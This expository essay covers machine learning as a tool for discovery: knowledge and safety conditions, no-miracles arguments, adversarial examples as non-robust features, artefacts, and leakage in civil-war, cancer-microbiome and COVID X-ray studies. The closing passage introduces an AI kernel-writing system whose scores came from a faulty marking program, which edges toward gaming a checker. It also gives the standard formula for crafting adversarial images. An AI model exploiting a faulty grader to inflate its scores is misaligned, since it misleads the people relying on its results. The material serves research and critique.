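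Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, accepts that a reliable model can justify a belief but argues that knowledge takes more. A person who reads 8:14 from a stopped clock, when it happens to be 8:14, has a true belief and a decent reason for it, but still does not know the time. In another standard example, a company runs 80% of the buses in a city. Blaming it for every bus crash would be right most of the time, but the percentage has no connection to any particular crash. Some models resemble the bus example, such as a program that answers "healthy" for everyone in a population where few people are ill.

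Vandenburgh argues that the missing condition is safety. A belief is safe if it could not easily have been wrong, meaning that it is also true in similar situations where the person would still hold it. A belief based on the stopped clock fails this test, because a minute later the clock would still show 8:14. Some of the COVID-19 detectors that relied on shortcuts fail it too. Researchers made artificial X-rays that combined healthy lungs with the background of a COVID-19 patient's image, and the models did worse on them. A model that depends on the background might be right about a real patient, but it would have given the same answer if that patient had been healthy.

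Safety depends on where people use the model. Vandenburgh imagines a detector that mistakes SARS, a related disease, for COVID-19. Its diagnoses can be safe in a hospital that rarely sees SARS, but in one with many SARS patients, even its correct diagnoses are unsafe, because the patient could easily have been one with SARS.

Vandenburgh allows that a model's results can be knowledge even if someone could fool the model. A zookeeper could paint mules to look like zebras, but visitors to an honest zoo still know that they are looking at zebras. On this view, KataGo's judgement of a position may be safe against an opponent who has never heard of the ring trick, but unsafe on a public server where people are trying it out. Vandenburgh also accepts some models that use an irrelevant feature. In his example, a program has to report whether x is 0 or 1. It computes z = x + 0.3xy, where y is an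 irrelevant number that is also 0 or 1, and answers "1" if z is above 0.5. The value of y affects the calculation but never the answer, so the answer is safe.

It is hard to say which situations count as similar. Vandenburgh points out that the distance between images does not measure this similarity. If a patient stands a few centimetres to the left, nearly every pixel may change, though the situation is almost the same. The two image files would be identical if a hacker replaced a healthy patient's X-ray with a copy of a sick patient's, even though the situations are very different.

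The safety test is also hardest to carry out for surprising results, where it would be most useful. Researchers knew which images to make for COVID-19 because the space above a patient's shoulders clearly has nothing to do with the disease. But nobody knows which features of the retina should reveal a person's sex, so nobody can yet make a photograph that removes only those features. This difficulty is practical, and it doesn't make a long track record an adequate substitute for the test. Even if such a record is enough for a doctor, a scientist who claims to have discovered something about the eye needs the model's success to come from the eye.

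### Would success otherwise be a miracle?

Another argument from success to knowledge comes from a long debate about scientific theories. In 1975 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. Darrell Rowbottom and colleagues adapted this "no-miracles argument" to AI in 2024. As Pizzochero and Ratti present it, a model that accurately represents its subject will probably succeed and one that does not will probably fail, so a successful model probably represents its subject accurately.

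Stated like that, the argument would ignore the base rate. Rowbottom and colleagues therefore include the frequency with which models in the field succeed. Let p be the share of accurate models that succeed, q the share of inaccurate models that succeed, and f the share of all models that succeed. Then:

share of models that are accurate: a = (f − q)/(p − q)

share of successful models that are accurate: p × a/f

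Suppose 90% of accurate models succeed, 10% of inaccurate models succeed, and half of all models succeed. Then half of all models are accurate, and so are 90% of the successful ones. These shares depend heavily on how often inaccurate models succeed. If shortcuts and leakage raise that rate to 40% and the other two rates stay the same, only 20% of all models are accurate, and only 36% of the successful ones.

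*Explaining AI's successes* (Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel, 2026) argues for a more modest conclusion, that successful models contain "quasi-representations", which would be representations if they were about anything. The paper doesn't call them representations because many philosophers think a representation has to be about something, and it is unclear whether anything inside a network is. Its example is GraphCast, an AI system for global weather forecasting. Pizzochero and Ratti think quasi-representations are close to what they call real patterns, regularities that allow a shorter description of the data. A hospital's staining method can leave such a regularity in its images, so their sense of "real pattern" is wider than the one used here.

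Pizzochero and Ratti's objection depends on what "success" means. If it means novel prediction in the strict sense, models almost never succeed, since most correct outputs are, on Pizzochero and Ratti's account, closer to accommodations. If it only means correct answers on new inputs, models often succeed, but training already explains why, so there is no miracle left to explain. They think success at a second hospital makes a better argument, but they count it as mostly accommodation too.

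A defender of the no-miracles argument can reply that training explains how people came to have a successful model, but not why it succeeds. An identical copy that appeared on a server by chance would work just as well, and something about the copy would have to explain its success. This reply seems right, and it weakens the claim that training leaves no miracle to explain. But it doesn't identify what explains the success, and for a network tested at only one hospital, the explanation could still be that the network responds to that hospital's staining. The no-miracles argument gives good reason to think that a successful model has picked up some regularity, but not that the regularity belongs to the thing studied.

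Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, goes further than quasi-representations and argues that deep learning systems often understand their subjects. He means that a system contains an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities, has a stable connection to its subject and supports reliable prediction. These conditions don't require the system to differ from people. Freeborn mentions the differences when he explains that this understanding falls short of the scientific ideal because the system's symbols do not line up with the parts of its subject and it does little to unify separate facts.

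### How different are the machines?

The discussion so far has granted step 2, that learners lack some human limits, but the evidence for a deep difference is mixed. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed people pictures that look like noise or abstract patterns to humans but that a network confidently labels as objects, and asked them to guess the network's label. In one experiment, people chose between the network's label and a random alternative. They picked the network's label about 74% of the time, when guessing at random would give 50%. People could not have done better than chance if the network's errors were wholly alien to them.

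Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed these data and ran further experiments in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* They found much weaker agreement, which depended on the choice of images and the task design, and no agreement for some well-known types of image. Choosing between two labels is far easier than naming the object unprompted, so Zhou and Firestone's result shows some overlap between people and networks, though probably not a large one.

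Andrews (2024), in *The Immortal Science of ML*, objects to step 2 on different grounds, arguing that machine learning depends on human assumptions, although many scientists and philosophers describe it as free of theory. People decide what to measure, at what scale and with which instruments, so their assumptions are in the data before training begins. They add more assumptions when they design the network, choose the error to minimize and judge the output. The "no free lunch" theorems support the general point by showing that no single learning rule works best on every possible problem. A learner therefore needs assumptions that suit its subject, and people usually supply them.

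Andrews's main example is AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its chain of amino acids. The program could not have been built without existing knowledge of proteins. It compares the chain with related chains from other species, because biologists know that amino acids which change together in evolution are often in contact. It also receives the known shapes of similar proteins. Its designers wrote a measure of error that gives weight to the orientation of each amino acid, and they penalized shapes that break the known geometry of the bonds between amino acids.

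Andrews contrasts it with a common practice in single-cell transcriptomics, the study of which genes are active in individual cells. The data can have hundreds of thousands of dimensions. Researchers use standard programs to reduce them to a two-dimensional picture, then infer cell types and paths of development from the clusters that appear. The biologists Tara Chari and Lior Pachter tested this in 2021 by fitting the same kind of data to arbitrary shapes, including a flower and an elephant. Those two shapes preserved the distances and structure in the data about as well as the standard pictures did, or better. Andrews calls the practice "intuition laundering", because scientists can see whatever they like in such a picture and then cite it as evidence.

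None of this makes step 2 false. AlphaGo first learned from records of human games and still played move 37. But a model that gets its labels, measurements and design from people can also pick up their mistakes, so its agreement with experts is not always independent support. Andrews's two cases also count against the argument from difference, because the method that used more human theory gave more trustworthy results. Still, two cases chosen to make a point are weak evidence for a general rule. A fairer test would compare many models that differ only in how much human knowledge their designers built in.

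## Are patterns that only machines detect real or artefacts?

Even a network that learns from human labels can use features of an image that people do not see. Much of the evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered or designed to make a model give a wrong answer. Some are noise-like pictures, such as those in Zhou and Firestone's experiments, and others are normal photographs with a change too small to notice. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, the philosopher Buckner (2020) describes a photograph of a panda that a network labelled "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence after such a change. In another of his examples, a face recognition system identified a man wearing glasses with a printed pattern as the actress Milla Jovovich 87% of the time.

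To make an adversarial example, an attacker turns the training procedure around. Training keeps the images fixed and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels of an image x to reduce the error for a wrong label t:

x_adv = the image x′ with the lowest loss L(x′, t), subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

The limit ε keeps the altered image close to the original.

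Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that networks with different designs and training sets give the same wrong answer to the same altered image. This suggested that the networks had learned something in common. Researchers had at first suspected overfitting, but if that were the cause, the image should not fool a network trained on other images.

### Training on images with the wrong labels

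Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that what the networks share is a set of features that really do help to classify normal images. Their definitions are easiest to state for two classes, say cats (y = +1) and dogs (y = −1). A feature f is any number computed from the image, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With E standing for the average over all images:

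- f is useful if E[y·f(x)] is greater than 0.
- f is robust if E[y·f(x + δ)] stays above 0 even when an attacker makes the worst permitted change δ to every image.

Suppose the average of y·f(x) is 0.6 for the shape of the ears, and an attacker can lower it by at most 0.1. The average stays at least 0.5, so ear shape is a robust feature. Some faint texture has an average of 0.4, which the attacker can lower by up to 0.9. That average can fall to −0.5, at which point the texture tends to indicate the wrong animal, so it is a useful but non-robust feature.

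To find out whether such features exist in ordinary photographs, Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes such as cats, deer and ships. They proceeded as follows:

1. They trained a network on the normal images.
2. For each training image, they chose a target class and altered the pixels slightly until the network gave that class as its answer.
3. They labelled the altered image with the target class. A person would still see a cat, but the label might now be "ship".
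4. They trained a new network on these images alone, then tested it on normal photographs with correct labels.

Even the largest permitted alteration, spread evenly over an image's 3,072 colour values, would change each value by less than 1% of its range.

The new network classified 63.3% of the normal test photographs correctly when the target classes were random. Guessing would give 10%, and a network trained on the normal images got 95.3%. In another version, the target classes followed a fixed rule, so the target for every cat was "deer", for example. Accuracy was lower, at 43.7%, but this result is better evidence because the visible features were now matched with the wrong classes. A network that had learned to call cat-shaped things "deer" would get normal cats wrong. The correct answers must therefore have come largely from features that people had not noticed. With nine broad classes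 from ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, accuracy was 87.9% with random targets and 64.4% with the fixed rule, compared with 96.6% for normal training.

### Removing the non-robust features

If non-robust features make networks vulnerable, removing them from the training images should make networks harder to fool. Ilyas and colleagues tested this using a robust network, which they produced by adversarial training. At each step, they altered the training images to fool the network and then adjusted its weights to correct its errors.

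They then rebuilt the training set. For each image x, they started from an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels until the robust network's last internal layer gave nearly the same values as it did for x. They gave the rebuilt image x's label. Since the starting image had nothing to do with that label, only features that the robust network used should have predicted it. As a control, they built a second set in the same way, using an ordinary network. They then trained new networks on each set by the ordinary method.

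| Training method and images | Correct on normal images | Under a weak attack (ε = 0.25) | Under a stronger attack (ε = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0% |
| Ordinary training, images rebuilt from the ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0% |
| Ordinary training, images rebuilt from the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Adversarial training, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

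Training on the images rebuilt from the robust network gave much better protection than training on the original images by the same method. Accuracy on normal images dropped by about 10 percentage points, which Buckner takes as a sign that the missing features had been useful. But the control also lost almost 8 points, so the rebuilding may have caused most of the drop. The adversarially trained network offers cleaner evidence, because it learned from the original images and still lost more than 4 points.

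### Leaks, ensembles and bugs

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published several replies, along with answers from the original team. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the images are unaltered. He trained a network briefly, until it classified 63.1% of the test images correctly, then had it label the 50,000 training images and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained only on these images, with their wrong labels, reached 49.7% accuracy on the normal test. He also used a network trained on handwritten digits to label pictures of clothing, so that a dress might be labeled an 8. A new network trained only on the clothing pictures with these labels recognized 91% of real digits.

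Wallace attributed this to distillation, in which a second network learns what the first has learned by training on its outputs. The first network had been trained on correct labels, and even its wrong answers contained information about what it had learned.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that this kind of distillation was their own hypothesis. The experiment also worked when the second network had a different design, so that network could not simply have recovered the first one's weights. It must have learned features from the first network, and only useful features would help with normal photographs. They gave the example of a half-trained network that associates green backgrounds with frogs. It may label a horse on grass "frog", and a new network can learn from that mistake that green suggests a frog.

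The reply answers Wallace, but the frog example also shows that a "useful" feature may only help to classify photographs from one collection. Green helps to identify frogs in this collection because of where people photograph them. The test photographs came from the same collection as the training photographs, so the experiment could not separate features of frogs from features of frog photographs.

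Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found another leak. An attack that pushes a picture of a cat towards "ship" may also make its visible features very slightly more ship-like, and a network can learn from that change when the labels are random. A simple model that Goh trained on robust features alone reached 23.5% accuracy with the random labels, so visible features probably explain part of the original 63.3%. With the fixed rule it reached only 6.81%, which is worse than guessing, so this leak does not explain the 43.7%.

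In a second reply, *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh distinguished two ways such features can arise. An ensemble combines many features that are nearly useless alone. Suppose 100 independent features each indicate the correct one of two classes 54% of the time. Their average can be right about 84% of the time, but an attacker can reverse it by shifting each feature slightly. A containment mixes a robust feature with a useless one that is easy to manipulate. For example, a feature might add a measure of ear shape to a measure of some meaningless variation in the pixels. It would predict "cat" only because of the ears, but an attacker could reverse it by changing the pixel variation.

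If networks relied mainly on containments, the attack in the fixed-rule experiment would have changed only the flicker, and the new network would have learned the wrong class from the ears. Engstrom and colleagues point out that the new networks did learn to classify normal photographs, so at least some non-robust features are useful by themselves.

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer to other networks, and a new network learns nothing useful from them. He regarded them as defects of one network. Engstrom and colleagues accepted this and said they had never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features.

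### What later experiments confirmed and corrected

The mislabelling result has held up. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated it on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) and got 62.0% accuracy with random labels and 33.4% with the fixed rule. The second figure is about 10 points below the original, but still far above chance. They also confirmed Nakkiran's finding that networks trained on adversarial examples designed not to transfer do about as well as guessing, with accuracies of 11.3% and 7.8%.

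Crawford and colleagues measured how common each kind is by training four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights. If an attack on the original also changes the copies' outputs, it has probably altered a feature that all of them learned from the data. If the copies' outputs hardly change, the attack has exploited a quirk of one network. About 40% of the successful attacks had little effect on the copies when the attacker could change each colour value by up to 3 levels out of 255, compared with almost none when the limit was 8 levels.

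Random flips, crops and small rotations also affected the two kinds differently. Ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong label about 95% of the time, but the examples designed not to transfer went back to the correct label about 86% of the time.

The experiment with rebuilt images has replicated less well. In Crawford and colleagues' repetition, the network trained on images rebuilt from a robust network classified only 2.0% of images correctly under an attack of 8 levels, compared with 61.6% for the robust network itself. Most of the successful attacks still exploited non-robust features, so rebuilding the images had not removed those features. According to Crawford and colleagues, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) took a similar gap as a sign that robust features alone are not enough to protect a network. Their own explanation is that the features a network learns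 depend on how it processes the images as well as on the images themselves.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) casts further doubt on a clean separation by arguing that non-robust features rely on the same underlying patterns as more robust ones. If so, some of what networks detect may be faint traces of things that people also see.

### Artefacts as a third possibility

A feature that works on new images is not random noise, but Buckner argues that it could still be an artefact. For example, a lens flare in a photograph gives useful information about where the light source is, although its shape depends on the lens as much as on the light. Buckner also gives an example from his own life. When he lived in Germany, sunlight flickering through the trees of one forest would give him a migraine aura, a jagged, shimmering shape that spreads across the field of vision. He had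 these auras nowhere else in the country, so an aura predicted perfectly that he was in that forest, even though it was not a feature of the forest.

Buckner proposes sorting features in three steps. The first uses held-out data to separate features that predict reliably from those that do not. The second divides the predictive features into those that people can recognize and those that they can't. The third divides the unrecognizable ones into artefacts and patterns that are really in the data. The mislabelling experiment helps with the first two steps but does little for the third. The second step is also imprecise, because a limit on pixel changes only crudely approximates what people can see.

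Researchers have already explained some artefacts of neural networks. Early image generators often left a faint checkerboard pattern in their pictures. Engineers traced it to how far the program's filters moved across the image at each step, and a different method of enlarging the image reduced it. Buckner wants similar explanations for non-robust features. He treats Goh's two types, ensembles and containments, as a start. He suggests that science might keep ensembles but has little reason to keep containments, since a better feature could always replace them.

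### Grue

One possible way to avoid the third division is to trust only features that people find natural. Buckner connects this idea with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Call a thing "grue" if it is green before a certain date, say 1 January 2030, and blue from then on. Every emerald examined so far fits "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are grue" equally well, but the first implies that emeralds will be green in 2031 and the second implies that they will be blue. The puzzle is why the evidence supports only the first.

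The definition of "grue" mentions a date and the definition of "green" does not, but this doesn't justify preferring "green", because it depends on which words a speaker learned first. Let "bleen" mean blue before 2030 and green from then on. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" could define "green" as "grue before 2030 and bleen afterwards", so for them "green" would be the word that mentions a date. Goodman concluded that the only advantage of "green" is that people have long used it in their predictions, which might be an accident of history.

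W. V. Quine gave a less pessimistic answer in 1969. He argued that people see green things as alike because noticing such similarities helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, so evolution gives some reason to trust the similarities that strike people as natural. But he also expected mature sciences to gradually replace natural similarity with the classifications used in their best-confirmed theories.

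The question arises again with neural networks because they have no evolved sense of similarity. Non-robust features are unnatural by Quine's first standard, but by his second they might deserve a place in science if they lead to better predictions. Buckner speculates that AlphaFold's success with proteins may depend on similar features that are spread along the whole chain of amino acids in a way people cannot grasp.

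A high score on held-out data is not enough to show which unnatural features to trust. In Pizzochero and Ratti's study, "cancer" and "cancer as it looks with the first hospital's stain" fit every slide from that hospital equally well, but they may give different predictions at the second hospital, just as "green" and "grue" do from 2030.

Rejecting every feature that people can't perceive would also be a mistake, because some of those features are real. Many animals have four types of colour receptor, while most people have three. Buckner notes that a patch of feathers that looks dull to a person may stand out to a bird and influence its choice of mate.

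The analogy supports keeping an open mind about non-robust features, but the evidence for the birds' colours is much better. A physicist can use an instrument quite unlike a bird's eye to measure the light the feathers reflect, and a biologist can observe how the birds respond. The main evidence that non-robust features do not depend on one network is that other networks share them. But those networks learned from similar photographs by similar methods, and triangulation would require methods that differ more.

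### The Gibbs phenomenon

A simple case from mathematics shows how an artefact can be informative and misleading at once. Take a square wave that equals −1 for x between −π and 0, and +1 for x between 0 and π, so that it jumps by 2 at x = 0. Engineers often represent a signal like this as a sum of smooth sine waves, known as a Fourier series. With N waves, the sum is:

S_N(x) = (4/π) × [sin x + (sin 3x)/3 + (sin 5x)/5 + … + (sin (2N − 1)x)/(2N − 1)]

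Just to the right of the jump, the sum rises above 1 before it settles down. The top of this overshoot is where the slope first reaches zero. The slope of S_N is (2/π) × (sin 2Nx)/(sin x), so the peak is at x = π/(2N). Adding more waves moves the peak closer to the jump, but its height soon stops changing:

| Number of waves | Distance of the peak from the jump | Height of the peak |
|---|---|---|
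| 1 | 1.571 | 1.273 |
| 5 | 0.314 | 1.182 |
| 10 | 0.157 | 1.180 |
| 100 | 0.016 | 1.179 |

The height has a limit above 1 because, at x = π/(2N), the sum turns into an approximation to the area under the curve (sin u)/u, built from N narrow strips. As N grows, the approximation becomes exact:

S_N(π/(2N)) → (2/π) × ∫₀^π (sin u)/u du ≈ (2/π) × 1.852 ≈ 1.179

The overshoot of 0.179 is about 9% of the jump. At any fixed point between 0 and π, the sum approaches the correct value of 1 as N increases, because the overshoot moves closer to the jump. But however many waves one adds, there is always a point near the jump where the sum is too high by about 9% of the jump.

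A matching dip occurs at x = −π/(2N), and the jump lies exactly halfway between the dip and the peak. The artefact can therefore be used to find the jump, but its height is not the true height of the signal. For example, an electrical recording of a heart might jump from 0 to 1 millivolt and be stored by a program as a sum of many sine waves. A doctor could use the overshoot to time the heartbeats, but an engineer who used its height to calibrate a pacemaker would read 1.09 millivolts instead of 1.

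### Does "artefact" depend too much on purpose?

Buckner notes that people often define artefacts as unintended or undesirable effects of processing. By that definition, the overshoot is an artefact for the engineer but not for the doctor. The lens flares in J. J. Abrams's first *Star Trek* film would not be artefacts either, because Abrams wanted them there. This definition makes the word nearly useless for judging discoveries, since a pattern could stop being an artefact as soon as somebody found a use for it.

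Defining an artefact by its origin, as a joint product of method and world, avoids this problem. The overshoot is then an artefact for both the doctor and the engineer, and their purposes only determine whether it does harm. But this definition can cover too much. Every photograph is a joint product of light and a camera, and even the colours of a bird's feathers depend partly on the eye that sees them.

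Testing a specific claim is more helpful than asking whether the whole pattern is real. For example, the same overshoot in a sum of sine waves could be taken as evidence that the original signal jumps at x = 0 and that it reaches 1.179. Adding more sine waves will not show that the second claim is false, because the peak stays at 1.179. Sampling the original signal directly will show this, and will also confirm the jump. People's purposes influence which claims they care about, but not whether those claims hold up under a different method.

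The same approach works for the retinal model. Suppose its score came from the imagined camera that brightens eyes with small pupils. The brightness would then be good evidence that a particular photograph, taken with that camera in a similar group of patients, shows a woman's eye, but no evidence that men's and women's retinas differ.

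## How do errors come to look like discoveries?

The camera that brightens some eyes is imaginary, but scientists and companies have announced real results that rested on comparable faults.

### Leakage in civil war prediction

Political scientists try to predict civil wars from facts about a country, such as its income and whether it is a democracy. For decades they used logistic regression, which weights each fact, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. In 2016 Muchlinski and colleagues reported much better predictions from a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, each a branching series of yes-or-no questions. Its AUC was 0.94 on a separate test set. Three more papers soon claimed similar advantages for complex methods, and all four appeared in leading journals.

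In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) found 12 papers that predicted civil war, used separate test data and shared all their code and data. Four contained errors, and these were the only four that claimed that complex methods outperformed simpler ones. If the errors had fallen on four papers at random, the chance of this match would be 1 in 495, though striking claims may also have attracted closer reading.

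The error in the 2016 paper came from imputation, which means filling in missing values with estimates. More than 95% of the values in the test set were missing, and 70 of the 90 variables had no values there. Muchlinski and colleagues filled in the training and test sets together and used the answer, war or peace, as one of the variables for making the estimates, so the estimates depended on the answers. For example, the values for agricultural exports as a share of the economy overlapped heavily between war and peace in the original training data, but the filled-in values did not overlap at all.

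This helped the random forest more than logistic regression. A random forest can learn that peace goes with a narrow range of values, whereas in logistic regression a higher value of a variable can only raise the risk or only lower it. Kapoor and Narayanan's 2022 preprint, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, gives the scores before and after they corrected the imputation. The first three models in the table use logistic regression and are named after the researchers who proposed them.

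| Model | Reported AUC | Corrected AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Fearon and Laitin | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Collier and Hoeffler | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| Hegre and Sambanis | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Muchlinski and colleagues (random forest) | 0.94 | 0.64 |

Kapoor and Narayanan also reproduced the effect in a simulation. They drew one number for each of 2,000 cases, from a bell curve centred on 0 for peace and 1 for war. The best possible rule, which answers "war" if the number is above 0.5, is right 69% of the time. They then deleted some of the numbers and filled them in with the faulty method. The measured accuracy rose as they deleted more numbers, although deleting 95% of them should have reduced it to about 51%, since a model can only guess when the number is missing.

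The errors were not visible in the published papers. Kapoor and Narayanan (2021) report in *(Ir)Reproducible Machine Learning* that they found them by reading the code. Two published critiques of the 2016 paper had missed the imputation error. Wang, who wrote one of the critiques, used the filled-in data to argue that complex methods were better, and so did Colaresi and Mahmood. Their results looked like independent support but came from the same flawed data. After correction, Wang's best complex model outperformed logistic regression by 0.01 instead of 0.14.

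The fourth paper, by Kaufman and colleagues, had a simpler leak. Its input variables included counts of ongoing civil wars from other databases, so the model was given the outcome it was meant to predict. The paper's best model was 99.0% accurate before correction and 97.5% accurate afterwards, the same as a rule that predicts last year's outcome will repeat.

Kapoor and Narayanan's corrections remove the evidence that complex methods have a large advantage. The corrected scores don't show that civil wars are unpredictable, and the researchers themselves warn that a test set with 95% of its values missing is a poor basis for measuring anything.

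Leakage is common in other fields too. Kapoor and Narayanan's 2023 survey found it in 294 papers across 17 fields. Their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024. One medical model on the list predicted high blood pressure from data that included whether patients took drugs for it.

These totals can't be converted into an error rate, because the list collects reviews that found problems. The share of affected papers also varies, from 18 of 122 in one review of brain imaging to 156 of 171 in a review of models that predict court decisions. AI as Normal Technology's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* says the total is probably a vast underestimate, since many fields have not looked for leakage systematically. This is plausible, especially because most reviews examine only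 the text of papers, not their code.

### Microbes in tumours

Imputation filled the empty cells of a table with values that revealed the answers the model was supposed to predict. In a famous cancer study, a different processing step did the same to cells that contained zeros.

*Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach* (Poore, Kopylova and colleagues, 2020) reported that different cancers contain different mixtures of microbes, based on a search for microbial DNA in samples from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public collection of genetic data from tumours. Models trained on these mixtures could tell one cancer type from the others, mostly with an accuracy of 95% to 100%, and some worked on DNA from blood. This suggested that a blood test might detect many cancers. The paper appeared in *Nature*, received about 600 citations and helped launch a company,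 Micronoma.

Gihawi, Ge and colleagues became suspicious because some of the models relied on microbes that nobody had found in people, including species from the ocean and extreme environments. They went back to the raw data and found two errors, which they describe in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings* (2023).

First, most of the "microbial" DNA was human. A sequencing machine outputs millions of short stretches of DNA, called reads. Poore and colleagues took the reads that earlier processing had not matched to the human genome and compared them with a database of microbial genomes. But between 1.4 and 3.3 million of these reads per sample were human. The database did not include the human genome, and many of its draft genomes contained pieces of human DNA labelled as bacterial, so the human reads matched bacterial genomes instead. In bladder cancer, the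 original study counted an average of 560,000 reads per sample from the bacterium *Streptococcus*, while the re-analysis found 36.

The second error explains the near-perfect scores. The samples came from different laboratories, so Poore and colleagues normalised the counts, adjusting them to remove differences between laboratories. Their adjustment gave samples of the same cancer type similar values even if the original counts were all zero.

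In an invented example, no sample in the table contains any reads from a certain virus. The first step adds 0.5 to each count, a common way to avoid zeros, and divides by the total number of reads. The second step replaces each value with the average for its cancer type, which is meant as a crude way to smooth out differences between laboratories while keeping differences between cancers.

| Sample | Cancer | Virus reads | All reads (millions) | After step 1 | After step 2 |
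|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Kidney | 0 | 10 | 0.050 | 0.0375 |
| B | Kidney | 0 | 20 | 0.025 | 0.0375 |
| C | Lung | 0 | 12.5 | 0.040 | 0.0300 |
| D | Lung | 0 | 25 | 0.020 | 0.0300 |

No single threshold separates the two cancers after the first step, but after the second, the rule "kidney if the value is above 0.035" is right every time. If the team normalises all its samples before choosing which ones to hold out, the held-out samples carry the same tags and the rule classifies them correctly too. The rule would be useless for a new patient, because the second step requires the diagnosis that the model is supposed to provide.

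Gihawi and colleagues could not determine exactly where the real normalisation went wrong, but its effects were similar. For one virus, 17,624 of the 17,625 samples had no reads. After normalisation, 71 of the 79 samples of a rare adrenal cancer had the same value, 3.078874655, and only 77 other samples had a value that low or lower. A rule based on this meaningless number would identify 90% of the adrenal cancers and wrongly flag fewer than 1 in 200 of the other samples.

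They then tested the whole procedure on data that contained no information. They selected samples and microbes for which every original count was zero, substituted the normalised values, and ran the original team's code. The resulting models typically detected 94% of the samples of a cancer type and correctly rejected 90% of the others. For 14 of the 32 cancer types, these models did at least as well as the published ones. This is very strong evidence that the normalisation alone could produce the reported accuracy.

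The original team defended its wider claim in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation* (2024), citing a separate group of patients in whom researchers had found microbes specific to cancer types. Retraction Watch's *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article* (2024) reports that *Nature* still retracted the original paper in June 2024, and that all its authors agreed. Rob Knight, who led the study, accepted that the retraction was warranted but said that the main conclusions were true, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Cancer blood test concepts may be based on flawed science*.

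More than a dozen other studies had used the same data. Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin (2025) withdrew one of them, which modeled patients' survival and drug response, in *Retraction Note* after an updated analysis failed to reproduce its results. A later survey of 5,734 samples from 25 cancer types found no link with microbes for many of them, according to ecancer's *In extensive sequencing study scientists find few links between cancer and microbiome*. Steven Salzberg, who speaks for that survey, also worked on the 2023 re-analysis, so the two studies are not fully independent.

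The claim that nearly every cancer has its own microbial signature failed, but the much less surprising idea that microbes live in some tumours has better support. *The new microbiome on the block* cites decades of laboratory evidence for a limited number of tumour types, and doctors have long known that certain viruses and bacteria can cause cancer.

### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

The kinds of leakage described so far come from mistakes in how researchers prepare the data. A shortcut can arise even if they prepare every image correctly, because the images contain an easy clue.

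Early in the pandemic, several teams reported that neural networks could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. The claim was attractive because hospitals already had X-ray machines and needed to sort patients quickly. DeGrave and colleagues re-examined such networks in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021). The networks did well on held-out images from the same collections as their training images, but much worse on images from other hospitals.

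The cause was that the images of patients with and without COVID-19 came from separate collections. Suppose that 80% of patients can be classified correctly from signs in their lungs, and 99% from a printed mark in the corner of the image, which only one collection uses. Training reduces the error, so the network comes to rely on the mark. The held-out images come from the same two collections, so the network gets 99% of them right as well. At a new hospital that prints the mark on every image, or on none, the network does no better than guessing if half the patients are ill. A network that had learned the signs in the lungs would still get 80% right, but a developer who compared the two on held-out images would have rejected it.

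Zech and colleagues had already reported in 2018 that pneumonia detectors trained on one hospital's X-rays failed on another's because of subtle differences in how the hospitals produced the images. Kapoor and Narayanan classify this as leakage too, since the test images don't represent the patients the claim is about.

A clue of this kind is easier to notice when people choose the features. In Ratti's example, psychiatrists can tell a program to use the thickness of the brain's outer layer, measured from a scan. Other psychiatrists can then ask whether that measurement is relevant to the illness. When a network builds its own features from the pixels, they have no list of features to examine.

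Some shortcuts also work at a second hospital, so a test there does not reveal them. For example, staff at both hospitals might X-ray the sickest patients in bed with a portable machine. A network that recognised the portable machine's images would then keep much of its accuracy at the second hospital without detecting the disease.

Roberts and colleagues (2021) reviewed 62 COVID-19 papers that used X-rays or CT scans, and Kapoor and Narayanan's 2022 preprint lists all 62 as having methodological pitfalls. The later Princeton list includes only 16 of them, apparently because its standard is narrower. Even by that standard, about a quarter had a fault that could inflate their scores.

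### High scores without doing the task

A model can also get a high score because the program that marks its work is faulty. This is a particular danger when a search program uses the score to decide which attempts to keep.

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the "AI CUDA Engineer", a system for writing kernels, the small programs that run calculations on Nvidia's graphics chips. A language model proposed kernels, and an evolutionary search kept the best and built on them. Sakana claimed these kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than ordinary code in PyTorch, a standard library for machine learning. A gain of that size would matter a lot, because training a large model consists mostly of such calculations.

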